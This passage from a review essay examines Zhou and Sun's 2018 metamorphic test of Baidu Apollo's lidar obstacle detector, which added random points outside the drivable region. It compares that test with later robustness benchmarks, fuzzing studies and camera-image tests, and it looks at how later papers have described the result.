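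Another alteration, which moved points on obstacles by uniformly distributed amounts, again caused no losses for the same three detectors, but 20 for PointRCNN and 379 for Apollo. These results would be expected if the alterations did almost nothing and PointRCNN and Apollo varied between runs anyway. This is only a suspicion, because the paper doesn't report how much Apollo's results vary between runs.

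If it is right, the 245 obstacles behind Apollo's 2.5% came from a null run. If each were in a separate frame, they would affect 6.5% of frames, more than the 2.7% of pairs that had violations when ten points were added. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SORBET also counts boxes that only shifted, and Apollo had changed since 2018. Still, this makes the result for ten points look less secure, but not the result for 1,000.

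SORBET also provides some evidence about short interruptions. The researchers replaced an obstacle's position in one frame with its position from the previous frame, then ran Trajectron++, a program that predicts where road users will go. Its predictions for the next second changed by an average of 1.8 metres along one axis and 1 metre along the other. An object tracker might compensate for a single missed frame, but an outdated position can still affect the car's later decisions.

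### Random background points in labelled scenes

The closest match to the 2018 noise is "background", one of 25 corruptions in the benchmark from *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It scatters random points evenly through the space that the frame covers, to imitate dust and other floating particles. The mildest of its five levels adds one point for every 45 in the frame, and the most severe adds one for every 20, or about 2,200 to 5,000 points in a frame of 100,000. The added points can land on the road or between the sensor and a car.

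The KITTI frames have labels, so the researchers could measure average precision. To calculate it, a tester ranks all of a detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each step, recall is the share of labelled objects found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the mean precision at a fixed set of recall levels, usually expressed out of 100. With 40 levels, it is

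AP = (1/40) Σ p(rᵢ),

where p(rᵢ) is the precision at recall level rᵢ.

The table gives the results for cars, averaged over the five levels of noise.

| Detector | AP on clean frames | AP lost (points) | Recall lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PV-RCNN | 86.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| PointRCNN | 82.8 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| SECOND | 83.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| BtcDet | 87.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| VoTr-SSD | 81.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
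| VoTr-TSD | 86.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| SE-SSD | 86.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| CenterPoint | 82.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Background points lowered the detectors' average precision by a mean of about 3.2 points and their recall by about 3.9. Simulated snow lowered the same detectors' average precision by about 46 points. For pedestrians, which only four of the detectors could find, the mean loss from background points was just 0.6 points.

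PointRCNN was the most fragile here, as it was in the SORBET experiment. It works directly on the points, whereas most of the others first group them into small boxes, which Li and colleagues suggest evens out random noise. Apollo also groups points into cells, but its 2018 network received the maximum height in each cell, and a single stray point can change that value completely.

Recent results for this kind of noise are harder to separate from the effects of other corruptions. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a public toolkit for testing lidar detectors to generate corrupted frames. Each frame received one of six corruptions at the second-highest level: added background points, rain, snow, position errors, higher point density, or lower point density. On these frames, average precision for cars fell from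 80.7 to 61.0 for PointRCNN and from 81.6 to 62.2 for SECOND.

Background points probably caused very little of that 19-point drop. In the 2022 benchmark, the losses at the same level were 57.1 points for snow, 25.8 for rain, 15.1 for lower local density, 13.7 for Gaussian position errors, 3.3 for background points and 2.1 for higher local density. These average 19.5 points, almost exactly the drop in 2026. If the corruptions were similar in both studies, background points account for about 3% of the total loss.

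Many newer tests don't include random points scattered evenly through a scene. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses the Robo3D benchmark, which has eight corruptions. *NUC-Net* (2025) lists them as fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. Snow and crosstalk between lidars can create false points, but neither spreads them evenly.

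### Comparing a detector with itself or with labels

| Experiment | What changed | Where | How much | Reference | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and Sun | Points added | Outside the drivable region | 10, 100 or 1,000 points | Output on the source frame | Share of pairs with fewer boxes |
| Toschi and colleagues | Points removed or moved | Whole frame | 25% or 50% removed; 10 cm errors | Output on the unaltered frame | F1 |
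| SORBET | Points moved, removed or added | Whole frame or labelled obstacles | From two points to 67% of an obstacle's points | Labels, before and after | Change in obstacles detected |
| Li and colleagues, background noise | Points added | Whole scene | 2.2% to 5% of the frame | Labels | AP and recall |
| Han and colleagues | Six corruptions, mixed | Whole scene | Level 4 of 5 | Labels | AP |

Comparing a detector's outputs with and without noise requires no labels, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses both times. With labels, testers can also tell which output is right when the two differ.

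Han and colleagues use both methods. They score their finished detectors against labels, but decide the order of the training examples by measuring how much seven existing detectors disagree with themselves when the noise is added. One part of that measure is

1 − M/Z,

where M is the number of boxes that match between the two frames. To get Z, they take the larger of the two box counts for each type of object and add these up.

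Suppose a detector finds the same cyclist in both frames, but finds a real car in only one frame and reports a false car somewhere else in the other. Then M is 1, Z is 2, and the score is 0.5, but Zhou and Sun's check would pass the pair.

### How small average losses fit with frequent violations

A loss of 4 points of recall sounds mild beside a violation rate of 33.5%, but the first figure is a share of obstacles and the second a share of frames. If a frame has k obstacles and a detector loses each one independently with probability q, the chance that it loses at least one is

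1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 4% and k = 10, the result is 33.5%, which happens to match the 2018 rate at 1,000 points. With ten obstacles in every frame, the violation rates at ten and 100 points would correspond to losing about 0.3% and 1.3% of obstacles. Ten is an assumption, because Zhou and Sun didn't publish the number of obstacles per frame. KITTI's test frames have about 5.5 labelled obstacles each, so a 4% loss there would affect 20% of frames.

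The benchmark also used more than 1,000 lidar points. Average precision fell roughly in proportion to the number of points added, by 2.1 percentage points at the mildest level and 5.5 at the most severe. If the same proportion holds below that range, 1,000 lidar points would reduce average precision by about 1 percentage point and recall by slightly more. In roughly 11% of frames with ten obstacles, a detector would then miss at least one that it would otherwise detect. By this rough estimate, Apollo in 2018 was more fragile than the typical benchmark detector, even though the benchmark placed points on the road as well.

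In average scores, new detections can also offset lost ones. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars in clean frames. With added points, it misses seven of those 90 but finds three it had missed before. Recall falls only from 90% to 86%, but all seven count as lost under MR1, which requires every obstacle from the source frame to reappear.

Average precision can also hide a lost obstacle when the test uses a much lower score threshold than the car does. If stray points push a pedestrian's score just below the car's threshold, the car no longer detects her. In the test, her box still counts and only ranks slightly lower, so average precision hardly changes.

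Counting boxes has the opposite weakness, because false boxes can offset missed objects in the total. In the 2022 benchmark, background points raised the share of boxes that overlapped no labelled object from 46.0% to 53.5%. The researchers call these "missed detections", although their definition describes false alarms. Recall fell much less than the share of correct boxes, so the detectors must have reported more boxes. Zhou and Sun's check would therefore have passed many frames in which these detectors lost a car. The effect was probably weaker with Apollo, since it reports only obstacles inside the drivable region and all the added points were outside it.

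### Whether retraining or filtering helps

Baidu suggested retraining on altered frames, and two of these studies tried something similar with other detectors. Han and colleagues retrained PointRCNN and SECOND on equal numbers of clean and corrupted frames. Average precision for cars in corrupted frames rose from 61.0 to 64.7 for PointRCNN and from 62.2 to 67.8 for SECOND, recovering between a fifth and a third of the precision lost to corruption. In clean frames, average precision fell by 0.6 points for PointRCNN and 3.6 for SECOND. The test used the same six types of corruption as the training, so unfamiliar noise would probably be harder for the retrained detectors to handle.

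SORBET retrained four detectors, not including Apollo's, on data in which two-thirds of the frames had small position errors. Retraining reduced the number of lost obstacles by 10.6% for Voxel R-CNN, 6.7% for PointPillars and 0.8% for PointRCNN. The fourth detector, TED, had lost none before retraining. Retraining looks useful, but these results give little reason to expect that it would have removed most of Apollo's violations.

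Another remedy is to delete isolated points before detection. Li and colleagues tried a filter that removes points unusually far from their 50 nearest neighbours. It cut the mean loss caused by background noise from 3.3 to 2.4 points. Across all 25 corruptions, however, the average loss rose from 11.0 to 13.6 points, perhaps because the filter also deleted real echoes from distant cars. The points that Zhou and Sun added would be easy for such a filter to remove, since they were typically several metres apart, but it might also remove the few points returned by a distant pedestrian.

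### The outside-the-road test itself

None of these studies repeats the 2018 test. The SORBET paper cites it, but its alterations cover either the whole frame or the labelled obstacles, and neither Apollo study describes a map of the KITTI streets that could supply a drivable region. The existing toolkits already scatter random points through a frame, so repeating the test on any of the eight benchmark detectors would only require keeping those points off the road and matching the boxes frame by frame. Repeating it on Apollo would also require a map and the March 2018 code.

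## How software-testing researchers used and extended the result

Software-testing researchers have used Zhou and Sun's method more than their result. Zhou and others have since applied metamorphic relations to simulated drives, camera images and more natural-looking lidar frames, but nobody seems to have studied the stray points beside the road again.

### Random scenarios first, relations second

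Zhou next tested Apollo in a driving simulator with Jia Cheng Han at the University of Wollongong in Australia. *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Han and Zhou, 2020) used a virtual world that refreshed its scenes frequently, so obstacles could suddenly appear or disappear. These scenarios were deliberately unrealistic and, like the random lidar points, tested how the software handles unexpected input.

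Fuzzing of this kind produces false alarms. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs at least

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7 metres.

If an obstacle appears 5 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it however good the software is. A tester who counted every such crash as a software fault would mostly be measuring how harsh the scenarios were.

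Han and Zhou therefore used metamorphic relations in a second stage to separate genuine failures from false alarms. To take an invented example, if the car stops in time for an obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead, it should also stop in time for the same obstacle at 30 metres. If it stops at 20 metres but crashes at 30, weak brakes can't be the reason. The tester can tell that something went wrong without knowing the car's stopping distance.

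| | Zhou and Sun, 2018 | Han and Zhou, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random element | Points added to recorded lidar frames | Obstacles that appear and disappear in simulated scenes |
| First sign of a failure | A violated relation | Unexpected behaviour during fuzzing |
| Purpose of the relation | To find failures | To separate genuine failures from false alarms |

In 2020 the testers found possible failures by fuzzing and used the relation to help decide whether they were real. The 2018 testers had used the relation to find possible failures in the first place, and had no further check on whether those were real.

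A relation that is too strict leads to false bug reports when it is the only detector, while a relation used as a filter throws away real failures if it is too weak. For example, a car that hits the obstacle at both 20 and 30 metres satisfies the invented relation, so a tester who relied on that filter alone would dismiss two crashes that a careful driver could have avoided.

Null runs check a second relation, that two runs on the same frame should report the same obstacles, so they could have filtered the 2018 violations in the same way.

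Han and Zhou recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%. This measures something different from the 2.7% violation rate for ten added points, and neither figure is a risk per journey. Han and Zhou's 2020 figure comes from simulated driving in scenes designed to be strange, so a harsher or gentler scenario generator would probably have changed it.

They also reported some of the failures to the Apollo team, which confirmed them. The developers' confirmation is valuable because an outsider's filter can still misclassify intended behaviour as a failure.

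Apollo may also react strangely if the simulator has a bug, for example one that moves an obstacle incorrectly. *Metamorphic testing of Advanced Driver-Assistance System (ADAS) simulation platforms* warns that a faulty simulator can make the test results useless, and applies metamorphic relations to the simulator itself.

In a doctoral thesis on the same approach, *Testing and Understanding the Robustness of Autonomous Driving Software*, Han (2023) cautions more generally that a driving system may be working as designed even when it does something the tester didn't expect, because its design may be too complex for the tester to understand fully.

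### An Apollo anomaly that was a misunderstanding

Han and Zhou also co-wrote a study that ran into this problem. *Preparing Future SQA Professionals* (Zhang, Pike and colleagues, 2022) describes an apparent fault in Apollo that turned out to be a misunderstanding. (SQA stands for software quality assurance.) Zhang, the first author, gives the details in a later doctoral thesis, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025).

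The team used metamorphic exploration, in which a tester guesses a relation from what they know of the system. A violation of that relation may reveal a fault in the software or a gap in the tester's knowledge, so the tester investigates before reporting a bug.

In the simulated scene, a car drove in the right-hand lane at a constant speed, 10 km/h in the source test and 15 km/h in the follow-up. Apollo's car started from rest behind it, caught up, and slowed down to match its speed. The testers could read the gap between the cars from Apollo's display tool, Dreamview, or calculate it from the cars' recorded positions. Their relation was that the two measurements should agree.

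Once the cars were moving at the same speed, Dreamview showed an almost constant gap, but the calculated gap shrank at first and then kept growing.

The testers repeated the scene with the front car parked. This time the calculated gap fell steadily until Apollo's car stopped, just as Dreamview showed. The discrepancy therefore appeared only when the front car was moving.

The cause was in the testers' own program. One Apollo module records the position of Apollo's car, and another records the positions of obstacles, but they do so at different rates. The program lined up the start of the two recordings and then compared them entry by entry. If the modules record f₁ and f₂ positions per second, then after t seconds the two recordings are

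|f₁ − f₂| · t

entries apart.

Suppose one module records the position of Apollo's car 20 times a second and the other records the front car's 10 times a second. The 100th entries then give the position of Apollo's car after 5 seconds and that of the front car after 10. At 10 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in those extra 5 seconds, so the calculated gap is about 14 metres too large, and the error grows with every entry. A parked front car has the same position in every entry, which explains why the discrepancy disappeared in that scene.

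After talking to experienced Apollo developers, the team wrote a new program that read both positions at the same moment during the simulation. The gap it calculated almost matched Dreamview's. Zhang blames the confusion mainly on documentation that didn't explain the different recording rates.

The relation was sound, since two measurements of the same gap at the same moment should agree, but the testers had failed to check it properly. Zhou and Sun can't have made the same mistake, because both outputs in each pair came from a single lidar frame. They could have made a comparable one if an error in converting coordinates had put some of the "outside" points on the road. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a violation count can't rule it out.

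The 2018 experiment is more vulnerable to a misreading of how Apollo works, because Apollo's documentation contradicts itself on whether outside points reach the network. If they do, Zhou and Sun misunderstood the software, as the 2022 team did.

Even if Baidu had explained in 2018 that the network receives the full frame by design, the finding would not have been a false alarm, because Apollo would still have been losing obstacles to stray points off the road. The 2022 team's anomaly, by contrast, disappeared once the team understood the recording rates.

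### The same idea with camera images

Zhang later tested Apollo's camera-based detector with a relation much like the one from 2018. The detector, which Apollo used before version 7.0, was a version of YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in pictures. Zhang divided each picture into an area containing the detected obstacles and a second area, then brightened the second area. Under the relation, the detector should still find the same obstacles in the first area.

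The test used more than 2,000 images, 20 ways of dividing the picture, and ten levels of brightness. In some altered images, the detector missed vehicles or pedestrians whose pixels had not changed.

Zhang's check was stricter than Zhou and Sun's. It first compared the number of obstacles, and if the numbers matched, it cut each detected obstacle out of the source picture and looked for a similar one in the follow-up results. If the best match scored below 0.8 on a standard measure of image similarity, the pair counted as a violation. It could catch a detector that loses a cyclist and gains a false object, which a simple count would miss.

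Most of the violations occurred when the edge of the brightened area was close to an obstacle. If Apollo's lidar network behaved the same way, many of the 2018 violations would have come from points near the missed obstacles. This is only a hint, because Zhang brightened large areas of a picture, but Zhou and Sun added single points to a lidar frame.

The pattern also raises a question about Zhang's relation. An object detector uses the pixels around an obstacle as well as those inside it, so a bright patch right beside a car might reasonably affect the result. Zhang answers with an example in which the detector missed an obstacle, then found it again when the bright area moved even closer. If the nearby brightness had hidden the obstacle, Zhang argues, moving it closer should have kept the obstacle hidden. One example is weak evidence for a general rule, but a person could easily see a car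 next to a bright patch, so it still seems fair to expect a detector to satisfy the relation.

### Natural-looking changes to lidar frames

Other researchers also altered lidar frames, but not by adding random points. *LiRTest* (2022), a testing tool by Guo, Feng and Chen, alters frames with simulated weather and affine transformations, which include moving, rotating and resizing. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) presents a tool that alters individual objects in a way meant to look natural. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), by Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, lists the tool's three relations as inserting an object, deleting one and applying an affine transformation.

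In simplified form, with D(A) for the set of obstacles that a detector reports in frame A, the expected results are:

- **insertion:** D(A with car c added) = D(A) ∪ {c};
- **deletion:** D(A with car c removed) = D(A) \ {c};
- **affine transformation T:** D(T(A)) = T(D(A)).

The last line means that if a tester rotates the frame by 10°, the boxes should rotate by 10° too. In practice, the tester has to allow for small differences between boxes.

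These relations are stricter than Zhou and Sun's O ⊆ O′, which allowed extra obstacles in the follow-up frame. Here, either a false obstacle or a missing one violates the relation. Testers can also check whether the detector detected the inserted car, which has no equivalent in the 2018 experiment.

More natural changes can also make it less clear what the right output is. If a tester inserts a van in front of a pedestrian, the tool should delete the points that the van would hide, and the detector may then reasonably miss the pedestrian. Simulated rain can remove so many echoes from a distant cyclist that no detector could find him. Zhou and Sun's follow-up frames were less realistic, but they kept every original point, so the detector had as much information about the pedestrian as before.

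*MetaLiDAR* reports 181,547 inconsistent behaviours across five lidar detectors. This total depends on how many tests the researchers ran, so it isn't a failure rate and can't be compared with the 335 violations in 1,000 pairs. It also doesn't show how many of the errors mattered, and very few errors did in the tests by Speth and colleagues.

Both tools also generated frames for retraining. *LiRTest* reports that retraining improved the detectors' precision, and *MetaLiDAR* reports a significant gain in robustness. *TauLiM*, another lidar tool built around a metamorphic relation, was designed to produce more labelled test frames, because existing datasets contain too few objects of too few types. These results give general support to Baidu's suggestion of data augmentation, but the tools alter weather and whole objects, so the results don't show whether retraining would help with isolated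 points off the road.

Speth and colleagues interviewed industry experts about known lidar defects and derived seven kinds of alteration from the answers, so an engineer can trace each test to a problem that someone in the industry considers real. This approach avoids much of the doubt about whether Zhou and Sun's points could occur on a real road, but it is less likely to reveal a failure that nobody has thought of.

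### How later papers describe the experiment

Researchers still cite the 2018 experiment in work on testing driving software, including *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) and *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025). Papers that describe the experiment generally get the procedure right but tend to accept Zhou and Sun's interpretation of the results.

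Yousefizadeh and colleagues correctly report that the random points were few and outside the region of interest. But they also say that the experiment revealed "fatal errors" and that the system could overlook "nearby" obstacles. The violation counts don't establish either claim, because they don't measure how far away the missed obstacles were or what a car would have done after missing them.

Zhang describes the results as a 2.7% probability that the car fails to detect obstacles on the road when ten points are added, and 33.5% when 1,000 are added. Zhou and Sun word it the same way, although the figures are only shares of frame pairs. Zhang also describes *LiRTest* as a test of Apollo's lidar perception, although its abstract mentions only "multiple 3D object detection models".

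Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* that Zhou and Sun discovered "previously unknown bugs" in Apollo and reported them eight days before the fatal Uber crash. The dates are correct, and Zhang mentions them too. Uber's software failed in a different way, though, and mentioning the two events together suggests a connection. "Bugs" is also too strong a word for the evidence, because the cause may have been a weakness in the network rather than an error in the code.

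None of these three accounts mentions the lack of null runs or the problem of counting boxes without matching them, though the same researchers' work gives good reasons to ask about both.

For instance, Liu and colleagues show how much a violation rate can depend on the tester's choice of tolerance. They tested neural networks that steer a car from camera pictures, and counted a violation when a measure based on the change in steering angle passed a threshold. For a network called Chauffeur, the average violation rate changed as follows:

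| Threshold | Average violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 37.8% |
| 0.02 | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |

The highest rate is more than 90 times the lowest, though only the threshold changed. Zhou and Sun's threshold was a loss of at least one box. With a threshold of two, the rate at 1,000 points would have been 33.5% or lower, but their published totals don't show how much lower.

Zhang's literature review describes a framework by Underwood and colleagues for testing Autoware. It uses statistical hypothesis tests because the software's behaviour can vary between runs.

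Yousefizadeh and colleagues measure how badly a simulated drive breaks a relation, rather than recording only a pass or a failure. Experts they consulted judged that most of the violations were real safety risks. Nobody has published a similar assessment of the 483 Apollo violations.

They also argue that an imperfect relation can still be useful because it can expose undesirable behaviour. This is a good defence of using the 2018 relation to find problems, since a developer can look at a suspicious pair and dismiss it if nothing is wrong. It gives weaker support for treating the 33.5% figure as the probability of missing an obstacle, because that figure includes any false alarms.

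### The lack of a published challenge

Nobody appears to have published a letter, critique or formal reply to Zhou and Sun's 2019 article, or to have rerun its test. That is only weak evidence in the article's favour, because most later researchers cite the experiment as an example of a method and don't need an exact violation rate for that. Rerunning the test would also mean getting old software working again to check a result that Baidu's developers had already called possible.

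Like the Apollo study, *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding lidar points to the side of a car's path, but it used Autoware. It inserted a patch of points into every lidar frame of a simulated drive. With the patch about 30 metres ahead and outside the lane, the researchers saw no unsafe change in the car's behaviour. With the patch in the car's path, Autoware treated it as an obstacle and planned to slow down. When the patch was close, the car braked and could not find a way around it.

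The result outside the lane doesn't contradict Zhou and Sun's. The points in the patch were clustered around a centre, not scattered singly across the surroundings, and a place outside the lane can still be inside the drivable region. Roberts and colleagues also judged the outcome by how the car drove. If Autoware had stopped detecting a parked car for a few frames, its driving might not have changed, whereas Zhou and Sun's check would have flagged any frame in which the obstacle count fell. The *FuzzSense* experiment was a first demonstration of a testing framework and didn't try to measure how often such failures occur.
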